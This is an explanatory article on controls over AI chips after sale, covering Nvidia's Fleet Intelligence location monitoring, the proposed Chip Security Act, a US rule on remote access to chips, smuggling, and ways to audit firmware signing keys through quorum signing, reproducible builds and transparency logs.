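Two controls apply to AI chips after their sale, and neither can switch off a chip. Nvidia requires some customers to install software that reports where their GPUs are, and a US rule limits which customers the owners of advanced chips may rent to. Congress is also close to passing a law on the location of exported chips.

### Nvidia's denial

In August 2025 Nvidia stated in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". China's internet regulator had just questioned the company about security risks in the H20, a less powerful AI chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and some American policymakers wanted exported chips to have a remote off-switch. Nvidia therefore had to reassure those who suspected its chips already had a switch, while also dissuading those who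 wanted to add one.

Nvidia objects to controls that could disable a GPU "without user knowledge and consent", especially controls hardwired into the chip. It accepts optional software that the user controls, such as the feature that lets people erase a lost phone. A disabling function in a firmware update would fit neither description, because it would not be hardwired and the user would not control it after installing it.

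No public evidence contradicts Nvidia's denial, though outsiders cannot fully check it because much of the firmware is secret. Even if the denial is accurate, it covers only current chips and firmware, and Nvidia holds the keys that could sign a disabling function in the future. Nvidia has used signed code to restrict a product before, when it slowed cryptocurrency mining on new RTX 3060 cards.

Nvidia compares a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. A firmware signing key gives the chipmaker less power, because the owner can refuse to install an update that would add such a switch.

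A Chinese company that owns H20s can also refuse new firmware, but refusing would not protect it if the chips already contained a hidden function. The main evidence that they do not is Nvidia's denial, which a regulator that distrusts American companies has little reason to accept.

### From an optional tool to a requirement

Nvidia's statement supported monitoring software that customers knowingly install. In December 2025 the company announced a tool of this kind, now called Fleet Intelligence. A data centre's staff install a small program, called an agent, on their servers, and it sends data to an online service that Nvidia runs. Nvidia made the tool compulsory for some customers less than a year later:

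| Date | Who has to use it | What a company loses by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Nobody; Nvidia announces an opt-in service | Nothing |
| May 2026 | Nobody; the service becomes generally available, free of charge | The monitoring itself |
| Early November 2026 | Cloud companies in Southeast Asia that want to be official Nvidia partners | Nvidia's endorsement and preferred access to its chips |
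| 30 November 2026 | Neoclouds outside the United States | Undisclosed |

The agent reads each GPU's power use, temperature, clock speed, memory use, workload and errors, according to Nvidia's documentation (2026). It also collects data on the server's processor, disk, network and drivers. It cannot send commands to the GPU. Nvidia describes the agent as read-only and has published its source code, so owners can check what it collects, but they cannot see what happens to the data inside Nvidia's service.

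The software can estimate which country a GPU is in from signal delay. It is less clear who can see that estimate. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that users do not have to share locations with Nvidia or the US government by default. An Nvidia spokesperson had said that regulators who wanted the data would contact users directly. But Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, wrote that Nvidia could see whether its chips had turned up in forbidden regions. Nvidia may learn roughly where some chips are anyway, because its attestation service records IP addresses.

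Fleet Intelligence also runs a daily attestation check on GPUs from the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100. For Hopper GPUs, the evidence comes from software on the owner's server, and a dishonest owner could alter that software to keep reporting GPUs that had been removed. Hopper GPUs can sign attestation reports for other purposes, so Nvidia might be able to extend the daily check to them.

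Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* quotes Nvidia as saying the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is a small share of the chips Nvidia has sold, since the company runs hundreds of thousands in its own cloud service alone. Most of the GPUs covered belong to owners who chose to take part, so the figure doesn't show how well the tool finds smuggled chips.

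Suppose a neocloud in Malaysia enrols 1,000 GPUs and then secretly ships 200 to China. It would switch off the agent on those 200 first, and the service would show only 800 GPUs reporting. The company could claim that the others were broken or in storage, and someone would have to visit and count them. The tool is useful because the drop gives inspectors a reason to visit. Nvidia says it will keep checking customers' sites after delivery.

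Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what penalties it will impose, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that Nvidia gave no timetable and did not explain how audits would verify location. Nvidia could presumably stop selling to a neocloud that refused to comply, but the agent gives it no way to disable the GPUs that the neocloud already has.

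### Is consent free when supply depends on it?

A neocloud that installs the agent so it can keep buying chips has consented in a formal sense. Whether it consented freely depends on its alternatives and whether it would lose something it already had by refusing.

Nvidia can reasonably argue that buyers choose freely. Nobody is entitled to buy next year's GPUs, and sellers often set conditions. The agent's code is public, so buyers can check what they are agreeing to. A neocloud that refuses keeps its working machines. PlayStation owners were in a worse position, because Sony withdrew online play from people who had already paid for a console that offered it.

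But a neocloud's business may depend on a steady supply of new Nvidia chips. Its customers have written software for them, and moving it to another maker's accelerators takes time and money. A company that has borrowed to build a data centre may be unable to wait. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that Nvidia had not clarified whether existing partners would have to enrol to keep their status. If so, they could lose a benefit they already have and have probably planned around.

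A new buyer that could go to AMD is therefore freer to refuse consent than an established neocloud with Nvidia hardware and large debts. The neocloud's customers have even less say, although the agent reports how heavily the GPUs they rent are used.

A company that accepts the read-only monitoring agent has not agreed to firmware that can stop its chips. But Nvidia could use the same pressure to get such firmware installed, much as Petrie proposed that governments do. Nvidia's requirement shows that a manufacturer is willing to use this kind of pressure, at least for a much milder measure.

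### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon give monitoring a legal basis. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group including Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster introduced a matching bill in the House, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. By November, the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

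On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to include the Act in the final defence bill. The bill had not yet been released when Eastland reported this for Bloomberg on 4 December, so the Act has not become law. Its chances are good, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but the White House could still ask for changes. In 2025 Nvidia led a successful campaign, with White House support, to remove another chip measure from that year's bill.

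The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) lists the options as inspections, sworn company statements, and systems in which the processor sends its position when it connects. The Act would not necessarily require a new function on the chip.

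How easily smugglers can evade the control depends largely on which option the Commerce Department accepts. A sworn statement relies on the signer's honesty, and a smuggler who already uses front companies would readily sign a false one. MIT Technology Review considers the signal-based system the hardest to evade, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, concluded in September that it was also the cheapest.

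The version the House committee passed would also require chip manufacturers to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. It would have the Commerce Department study further safeguards against misuse and theft, which could lead to stronger controls.

The Act would give the government no way to disable a GPU that a location check placed in a forbidden country, though the government could investigate the seller and prosecute anyone it could reach. The requirement applies to chips that companies send abroad, so it may not cover chips exported before it takes effect.

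Foster wants to go further and plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced processor. Each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting. That would be much closer to the offline licensing that Petrie proposed, though a check made only on connection would do little to restrict a chip that stays offline. Processors already in use would probably need new firmware before they could verify a licence.

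The chip industry has questioned whether even location checks are practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Act and called its requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply, but they put nothing in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed it.

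Nvidia's requirement of 30 November that foreign neoclouds use a location tool supports Foster's account to some extent, since Nvidia evidently thinks the tool works on cooperative customers. This does not show that the tool would work on owners who want to deceive it, and the industry's doubts are more reasonable in their case.

### A legal rule that reaches installed chips

The US government has already restricted the use of chips in foreign data centres without changing the chips' firmware. Chinese companies generally cannot buy Nvidia's most advanced chips without a licence, but many rented them from data centres in Southeast Asia. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, issued a rule against these rentals, effective 19 November 2026.

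The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies that are based in certain countries or have an ultimate parent based there. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) lists China, Russia, Iran and North Korea among these countries, and the rule also covers Macau.

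The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is roughly how many trillions of operations it performs each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800. The limit is therefore about 760 H100s (12,000,000 / 15,800), close to the 750 given in press reports.

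The duty to get a licence can continue after chips are exported. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already in a foreign data centre can come under the licence requirement if their use changes. Suppose a neocloud in Japan bought 2,000 H100s in 2025 and rents them to local firms. Before renting 1,000 of them to a Chinese AI developer, it must get permission from BIS, even though the chips and their firmware have not changed.

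Companies that were already renting out more than the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The deadline is 17 February 2027, and companies that miss it risk restrictions on future exports to them.

A legal rule can make distinctions that simple licensing firmware cannot. Petrie's meter treats every calculation alike, whereas BIS can permit one customer and refuse another. BIS has also exempted the recommendation systems used by online shops and social media companies. The rule applied to every covered data centre on the day it took effect, and nobody had to install anything.

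A chip keeps running even if its owner ignores the rule. BIS depends on data centres to find out who their customers are and who owns those customers. A Chinese developer could rent through a front company with false ownership records, and Fleet Intelligence would not reveal this, because the tool reports where a GPU is and how busy it is, not who is renting it. Under the rule, if a data centre cannot or will not supply enough information about its customers, its supplier has to treat that as a warning sign and resolve it. This check catches missing records more easily than convincing forgeries.

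The rule still had large effects within days. Nvidia told the companies that build servers around its chips to stop shipping them to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, a Financial Times story. Some banks stopped lending to a project that was meant to supply computing power to ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, and had about $500 million in credit. An executive at a cloud provider complained that nobody knew how to apply for the new licence while the 90 days were running out. The rule put pressure on companies through supply and credit, and these companies want to keep doing business with American suppliers.

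The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS had advised that renting out computing power was not subject to its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had also supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the added authority. The House passed that bill in January 2026, but it stalled in the Senate. The department now says its regulations have prohibited such rentals to Chinese companies since 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

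If a court disagreed, it could strike down the rule, and owners could return to their old customers at once. A firmware restriction would be harder to undo. Even if a court declared it unlawful, the chips would stay restricted until Nvidia signed new firmware and owners installed it.

### Smuggling and wider exports

Supporters of controls on the chips themselves argue that paperwork has failed. Transformer cites reports that vendors in Shenzhen openly sold H100s, and that Nvidia chips worth $1 billion reached China in three months. Smugglers often use a shell company to import GPUs legally into a country such as Malaysia, then relabel them and send them on. The shell company then disappears. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at IAPS, says some shipments contain 10,000 GPUs. That is more than 13 times the number of H100s that would reach the new limit on remote access. In March 2026 the US Justice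 Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China.

Nvidia says the chip diversion that authorities and journalists have found is insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has. That may be true, but Nvidia has an interest in saying so, and nobody has a complete count of smuggled chips. A few large shipments could matter a great deal to one developer even if they added little to China's total.

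BIS has few staff for the number of companies it oversees. An automatic check would let them concentrate on chips that had moved or stopped reporting. This seems to be the best argument for location monitoring, and it holds even if the check misses some smugglers, as long as it narrows the search.

Better monitoring might also allow more exports. When a government cannot tell an honest buyer from a front company, it tends to restrict the whole country. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because chips sent there are more likely to be diverted, with an exception for certain American companies. A Malaysian hospital that could prove its GPUs had never left the building would have a good case for an exception too.

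Proof of location would not be enough for a neocloud, however, because a GPU in Kuala Lumpur can pass every location check while it trains a model for a company in Beijing. The government would also want reliable information about customers before it relaxed the rule, which location tools don't provide.

### Security, trust and other suppliers

Nvidia's main argument against a kill switch is that attackers could use it too. The company cites the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency promoted in 1993. The chip encrypted communications but gave the government a way to read them. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and users did not trust it. Nvidia also points out that hospitals use its GPUs in CT scanners and that air-traffic radar systems depend on them, so an attacker who gained control of a kill switch could endanger people who have nothing to do with AI development.

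This is a strong argument against a function that can disable chips remotely. A stolen signing key is already dangerous, but the thief would have to install malicious firmware on each machine, and a built-in switch would remove that obstacle. The argument is much weaker against a read-only agent, which could leak the location and workload of valuable hardware but has no command to stop it.

Opponents also warn that foreign buyers will lose trust in American chips and turn to other suppliers. The H20 dispute shows that suspicion can arise even when, as in August 2025, no US law requires Nvidia to track or disable its chips. A buyer that expects to own its accelerators for five years has to consider what firmware a future government might order the manufacturer to sign.

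China is promoting its own chips, but despite distrust of Nvidia, its leading AI laboratories still rely heavily on the company's chips, especially for the early stages of training, according to CNA. Buyers will tolerate considerable risk while the alternatives are worse, so the warning will be more convincing if rival chips catch up.

Legal restrictions can also drive customers away. A Malaysian company whose order Nvidia will not ship has a more urgent reason to look for another supplier than a company that has to install a monitoring agent. If monitoring persuaded the government to approve more sales, Nvidia might keep more customers than it lost.

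Opponents have a stronger case when they say that mild controls tend to grow. Fleet Intelligence went from optional to compulsory for foreign neoclouds in about a year, and Foster announced his plan for operating licences before Congress had passed the law on location. Both steps were public. Congress could reassure buyers by allowing location checks while prohibiting kill switches, but buyers abroad would still have to trust that nobody with access to the signing keys had secretly made an exception.

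## Who could audit the holders of the signing keys?

No single auditor could fully check a signing authority. Large customers, security firms, governments and international bodies each lack something they would need, such as access to the firmware, independence from the manufacturer or the power to act on a finding, but they could divide the work. They would have to look for the problems seen in four documented cases: a stolen key, a carelessly handled key, a court order to sign, and a restriction hidden in the manufacturer's own code.

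### Stolen and leaked keys

Nvidia said it learned of an intrusion into its network on 23 February 2022 (TechTarget, *Hackers using stolen Nvidia certificates to sign malware*, 2022). The intruders, a group called Lapsus$, leaked files that included two of Nvidia's code-signing certificates. Days later, researchers found malware signed with them (ITPro, *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection*). The certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018, but Windows still accepted them for drivers (HotHardware, *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware*).

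These certificates are for signing Windows drivers and programs. A GPU uses different keys to check its firmware, and there is no public evidence that Lapsus$ obtained those. The group did demand that Nvidia remove the cryptocurrency mining limiter from its graphics cards.

Lapsus$ was an unsophisticated opponent. The Cyber Safety Review Board (2023), a US government panel, counted eight to ten known members, some of them teenagers, and received no evidence of ties to a state. The group relied heavily on tricking employees and openly advertised for insiders at the companies it wanted to attack. A government that wanted to free its AI chips from a licence requirement could put far more money and skill into stealing a key.

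A company can also lose control of a key without being hacked. American Megatrends International (AMI) supplies start-up firmware to PC manufacturers, and its sample code included a test version of the Platform Key, which controls a PC's Secure Boot settings. AMI expected manufacturers to replace the test key with their own, and some of the test keys' certificates contained the words "DO NOT TRUST". Many manufacturers shipped the test keys anyway. The security company Binarly disclosed the problem in July 2024, and its *PKfail* lists almost 900 affected devices.

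The private half of one test key had also leaked. Someone who apparently worked for a contract manufacturer had posted it publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub, in a file protected by a four-character password. Anyone who guessed the password could get past Secure Boot on every device that trusted the key. Slides from a later conference talk, *PKfail* (2024), mention cash machines, payment terminals and voting machines among the devices with untrusted keys.

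Outsiders could have caught this mistake much earlier, because the warning was in the firmware files themselves. Manufacturers released affected firmware from May 2012 to June 2024. Binarly found the keys by scanning its own collection of firmware, and more than 10% of the files had one. Manufacturers then responded quickly to the publicity. *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025) reports that by May 2025 Binarly had found no affected devices among that year's releases.

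Keys recorded in fuses are harder to replace. In 2023 criminals stole four private keys from the computer manufacturer MSI. These keys protect the start-up firmware of 116 MSI devices. Matrosov and Pagani still found leaked keys of this type in firmware released in 2025.

### A court order to sign

In 2016 the FBI wanted to search an iPhone used by one of the attackers who had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The phone would erase its data after ten wrong passcodes. On 16 February Sheri Pym, a magistrate judge of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, ordered Apple to disable the erasure, let the FBI enter passcodes electronically, and remove the delays that software added between attempts (*Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search*, 2016).

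The order suggested that Apple supply a "signed iPhone Software file" containing the phone's unique identifier, so that the file would run only on that phone. The phone belonged to the attacker's employer, San Bernardino County, which had agreed to the search. The FBI still needed Apple because an iPhone rejects system software that Apple has not signed.

Apple said in *A Message to Our Customers* (2016), published the same day, that the demand threatened its customers' security. It later argued in court that the software would create a backdoor to all such phones, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Search of an Apple iPhone*. The identifier in the file weakens that objection, because it would have prevented the FBI from reusing the file on another phone. But once Apple had written the software, complying with a second order would have required little more than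 a new identifier and another signature.

No higher court settled the question. On 28 March the government said it had got into the phone without Apple, and the next day the judge cancelled her order (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, *Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order*, 2016). A government could try the same approach to make a chipmaker sign a restriction, or an exception for a favoured owner.

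Apple could fight this order openly because it was public, but some other demands are secret. In Britain, a company that receives a technical capability notice, which can require it to help with surveillance, may not reveal the notice without permission. An auditor who looked only for theft and carelessness would miss a signature that a company made properly but under secret legal pressure.

### Locks hidden in trains

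In 2023, regional trains built by the Polish company Newag repeatedly failed to run and displayed messages about supposed faults. A train operator asked the independent workshop SPS and the ethical hacking group Dragon Sector for help. They found that some trains would lock themselves under certain conditions, according to Spider's Web's *Polski producent pociągów pozywa hakerów. Firma ma tupet po tym co robiła* (2026). One lock counted the days a train had stood idle. Another used GPS to detect that the train was at an independent workshop.

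Newag denies that it programmed its trains to punish customers who used other workshops. It says outsiders who interfere with the software could endanger passengers. Poland's competition authority has opened an inquiry. Newag has sued SPS and members of Dragon Sector in two courts for a total of more than 11.5 million zlotys, alleging copyright infringement, unfair competition and damage to its reputation.

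If these locks were in the factory code, as the researchers say, better protection of signing keys would not have prevented them. The researchers found the locks because they had physical access to the trains, the skill to analyse the software, and a customer who wanted answers. The lawsuits could discourage others from looking, so an auditor of AI chips would need a legal right to examine the firmware and publish the results.

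### How can several people guard one key?

A signing authority can keep its private key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs files internally without revealing the key. An intruder on the authority's network then cannot simply copy the key, but might still get the module to sign a malicious file. The authority therefore also has to control who can use the module.

The internet's root zone has one of the most public systems for doing this. The root zone is the top level of the directory that turns names such as example.org into network addresses, and one key vouches for everything below it. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that manages the key, keeps it in modules at two sites in the United States. About four times a year it holds a signing ceremony:

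1. ICANN publishes a script in advance and broadcasts the ceremony live.
2. Staff open one safe that holds the module and another that holds smart cards in locked boxes.
3. At least three of the site's seven volunteer key holders, who come from outside ICANN, unlock their boxes and use the cards to activate the module.
4. An administrator loads the file to be signed and reads out its hash. The company that maintains the root zone confirms that the hash matches the file it sent.
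5. The module signs the file.
6. Staff lock everything away, and ICANN publishes the recordings and logs.

ICANN's signing procedure makes it very hard for a single dishonest employee to make a secret signature, but it is slow and can fail for ordinary reasons. In February 2020 a faulty safe lock delayed a ceremony by several days. Two months later, during the pandemic, ICANN had some volunteers send in the keys to their safe deposit boxes and signed nine months' worth of material in one session to avoid another gathering.

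A chipmaker that had to fix a security hole overnight could not wait for volunteers to fly in. It could reserve the ceremony for a top-level key, which would authorise an everyday key for a few months or for one type of chip. Thieves who took the everyday key could misuse it only within those limits. However, the ceremonies would not show what the company had signed with the everyday key in between.

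Companies also choose how many keys to use. Matrosov and Pagani found 154 different Platform Keys in Lenovo's firmware but only six in Acer's. A company can guard a few keys more easily, but one theft then affects many more devices. For his chips with built-in off-switches, Petrie suggests separate licensing keys for different batches. He also wants encrypted backups in several places, because if someone destroyed every copy of the keys, the chips would stop working permanently.

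### Three signatures out of five

Under quorum signing, a signature is valid only if a set number of separate key holders take part. Suppose five organisations hold keys and any three can approve firmware. If an attacker has a 5% chance of compromising each one, and the chances are independent, the probability of capturing at least three is:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00116

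That is about 0.12%, compared with 5% for a single key holder. The same calculation gives the chance of deadlock. If each organisation is unavailable 5% of the time, three or more will be unavailable together about 0.12% of the time, leaving at most two, too few to approve anything.

| Signatures needed from five holders | Chance of capture | Chance of deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
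| 3 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 23% |

Requiring more signatures makes the key harder to capture but also delays urgent repairs, so the best number depends on which failure would do more harm. A group might require three signatures for a security fix and four for a new restriction, but someone would then have to decide how to classify each update.

The figures understate the risk if the five holders share a weakness. If there is a 1% chance that all five are compromised at once, for example by a flaw in a security module they all use or a law that binds them all, the chance of capture rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%. Five offices of the same company, or five agencies of the same government, would give much less protection than the table indicates. Petrie suggests that licences might need signatures from two-thirds of a group of approved regulators. Such a group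 would be safest if its members answered to different governments.

A manufacturer could introduce quorum signing without changing chips it has already sold. In a threshold signature, each holder uses a share of one private key, and together they produce a single signature that an existing chip can check. But because the manufacturer created the original key by itself, the other holders would have to trust that it had destroyed every complete copy, which is almost impossible to prove.

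### Does the firmware match its source code?

Quorum holders who cannot tell what a file does are only approving a hash. An auditor would normally judge the firmware by reading its source code, the version that programmers write. The auditor then has to confirm that the firmware on the device came from that code.

Reproducible builds let an auditor check what the holders of the signing keys have signed. The manufacturer gives the auditor the source code, the exact versions of the tools that turn it into firmware, and the settings. The auditor builds the firmware independently and compares its hash with the hash of the official file, with the manufacturer's signature removed. If the hashes match, everything in the official firmware came from the source code and the tools. Harmless details such as the time of the build can change the hash, so the programmers have to remove them first. Debian,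 a widely used version of Linux, has done this for most of its software.

From 2010, a centre funded by the Chinese company Huawei and supervised by British intelligence officials reviewed the source code of Huawei products for British telephone networks. The centre's oversight board reported in 2018 and 2019 that it could give only limited assurance, partly because the reviewers, despite years of access to the source code, could not confirm that the code they had read was the code running in the networks.

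Signed firmware can match an independent build and still contain a backdoor. The backdoor can look like an ordinary mistake in the source code, or a corrupted build tool could insert it into every copy. Building the firmware with tools from different suppliers reduces the risk from a corrupted tool, but somebody still has to read the code to look for backdoors in the source.

### What a paid review can find

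Manufacturers rarely want to publish their source code. The Open Compute Project's S.A.F.E. programme, launched in 2023, lets them show it to an approved security company instead. The company reviews the code and publishes a short signed report with the firmware's hash, so customers can check whether they are running the reviewed version.

Microsoft paid the security company NCC Group for an early review under the programme, which covered Caliptra's firmware. *Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues, 2023) describes 30 person-days of testing by two consultants. It lists 26 issues: two high-risk, five medium-risk, six low-risk and 13 for information only. Caliptra's developers fixed 25 and accepted the risk of the other, which was minor.

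One of the high-risk flaws affected secure boot. Caliptra shared a hashing circuit with the rest of the chip, so a malicious component elsewhere on the chip could interfere at the right moment and make Caliptra check a clean file but then run a malicious one. The reviewers found this flaw before the design was in wide use, which is a strong argument for outside review.

The same short review left a lot out. The consultants did not have time to read all of the hundreds of sections of code where the programming language's usual memory protections did not fully apply. They also had to work from an outdated copy of one specification because the current draft was private. NCC Group does not guarantee that its findings will prevent a future breach. The review covered open code for a small part of a chip, whereas an AI accelerator runs much more firmware, most of it secret.

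Microsoft's objectives for the review concerned attackers, such as whether someone could bypass the firmware checks. A restriction the manufacturer added on purpose would pass those checks. A reviewer looking for something like the Newag locks would need different instructions, such as to find every condition under which the chip slows down or stops, including any that depend on the date, location or owner's identity.

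### A public list of everything signed

Even a thorough review covers only the firmware the manufacturer hands over. A manufacturer could give reviewers a clean version and send one customer something else. A transparency log guards against this by recording every file the manufacturer signs. The log is public, and nobody can remove or change an entry unnoticed.

The log hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until one hash remains, called the root. Changing any entry changes the root.

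Suppose a log has eight entries and an owner wants proof that it contains the third. The owner hashes that entry, and the log supplies the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. With these, the owner can calculate the root and compare it with the published one. Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof, so a log with 2²⁰ entries (about a million) needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

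However, whoever runs the log could keep two versions of it, showing the public an honest log and one targeted owner a false log that includes the special firmware. The proof would be valid in the false log, so the owner would notice nothing.

Independent witnesses can prevent this. Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015), in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*, propose a system called CoSi, in which a device would accept an update only if enough witnesses had also signed it:

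1. The manufacturer sends each new log entry to a group of witnesses before releasing the firmware.
2. Each witness checks that the new log extends the old one and has no second file for the same version number.
3. Witnesses who find no problem add their signatures, which CoSi combines into one of roughly 100 bytes.
4. The device checks the manufacturer's signature and the combined one, and rejects the file if too few witnesses took part.

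In a test, 8,000 simulated witnesses signed a statement in about two seconds. An attacker with the manufacturer's key would also have to control many witnesses or let honest ones see the false firmware. The combined signature comes with the file, so the check would also work in an isolated data centre.

Syta and colleagues were partly concerned that governments might force or bribe companies to send compromised updates to particular users. If the San Bernardino iPhone had required witnesses, the witnesses would have seen Apple's special file before it could run. They could not have overruled the court, but no government could have kept such a file secret from them. Witnesses do not have to understand the firmware. They would notice if two different files were both labelled version 8, but not if the manufacturer put a restriction in everybody's version 8.

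Two large companies already publish similar logs. Google began logging the official firmware of its Pixel phones in 2023. An owner can use a computer to check whether a phone's firmware is in the log, but the phone does not require this check. Few owners are likely to check, but even a few could expose a false version if they received it.

Apple goes further with Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too large for an iPhone. Apple logs the software for these servers and publishes it for researchers to inspect. Before an iPhone sends a request, it automatically uses remote attestation to confirm that the server runs software from the log, and it sends nothing if the check fails. But Apple makes the phones, the servers and the log, so outsiders still have to check that everyone sees the same log.

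### Who would do the auditing?

| Auditor | Access | Skill | Independence | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large customers | Good, if they bargain for it | High at the biggest cloud companies | Partial, because they need the manufacturer's chips | Can delay updates or buy less |
| Paid assessors | Whatever the client provides | High | Weak if the manufacturer chooses and pays them | Can publish, if the contract allows |
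| National security agencies | Strong over companies at home | High | Independent of the manufacturer but not of their government | Strong at home |
| Rival states together | Only what they agree to give each other | High among the major powers | Strong, because they distrust one another | Each could withhold a signature |
| International body | Set by its members | It would have to recruit experts | Fairly strong | Usually limited to reporting |

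Large customers are the easiest auditors to start with. A cloud company that spends billions on accelerators can ask for source code, reproducible builds and advance notice of changes, and it can test updates on its own machines. It also has a strong reason to look for any function that could stop its business. But it may prefer to settle a problem privately, and it has little reason to defend a small neocloud or a foreign competitor. When chips are scarce, it may not want to offend its supplier.

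Paid assessors have the skill but depend on the client for access and income. Customers could reduce this conflict of interest by paying for the review jointly and choosing the reviewer themselves. Petrie likewise wants researchers with no ties to chipmakers to examine his licensing firmware, because chipmakers may care more about keeping costs down.

A national security agency would be a capable auditor because it can demand access and keep what it learns secret. But that secrecy would do little to reassure foreigners, especially since part of the agency's job may be to use security flaws against other countries. If a US agency declared Nvidia's firmware free of backdoors, a Chinese buyer would have no more reason to believe the agency than to believe Nvidia.

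Rival states could check each other, since each would want to expose a function that favoured the other. A state that found an accidental flaw during a joint review might keep it secret to use in an attack, so their audit agreement should require states to report flaws to every member and the manufacturer within a few days. Manufacturers would resist showing their designs to a rival government.

An open design would make firmware easier to audit. Petrie and Aarne want outside auditors to be able to examine flexHEG's guarantee processor. They warn that auditors would find it harder to check firmware on proprietary chips, which include every AI accelerator Nvidia has sold.

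Auditors would also have to check that the manufactured chips match the design. Petrie suggests taking a sample of chips apart and photographing their circuits. If a manufacturer had altered 1% of its chips, the chance that a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If it had altered only one chip in 10,000, the chance would be about 3%. Sampling would therefore probably detect a change to a whole product line but miss one aimed at a single customer.

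An international body could audit the key holders using experts from several countries, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material. That agency's inspectors can report a violation, but they rely on governments to act. A new body for chips would have the same weakness and would take years to negotiate and staff. Until then, the most realistic option is probably a public log with witnesses in several countries, plus reviews commissioned by large customers. The witnesses would not need the source code, so governments that distrust each other could take part without revealing secrets.

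### What an audit would miss

A log protects an owner only if something rejects firmware that is not in it. An H100 would run a file that Nvidia had signed but not logged. Nvidia could add a log check to new firmware, but the older start-up code on the chip would still accept signed firmware that lacked the check. Owners of existing chips would therefore have to compare every update with the log before installing it. If a chip also required the owner's signature, the owner could refuse to sign anything unlogged.

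Offline licensing creates a different problem, because a regulator can stop a chip by not issuing a licence. A log of signed licences would show every approval, and could reveal that a favoured company had received far more than its share, but it would not show who had asked for a licence and received no answer. If the regulator also logged each request when it arrived, along with a deadline and the decision, an owner could prove that the regulator had delayed or refused.

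The log still could not show whether the refusal was justified. Suppose a regulator stops licensing a neocloud's chips, saying it suspects that the company is a front for a smuggler. The cryptographic records would be valid even if the regulator's real motive was to help a competitor. A court or an appeals panel, rather than a firmware auditor, would have to examine the evidence, some of it probably secret.

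The panel would also have to decide appeals quickly. The sample licence in Petrie's design lasts less than a week, so an honest company could lose its customers before anyone heard its appeal. A temporary licence would keep the company in business until the panel decided, but it would also let a smuggler keep computing.
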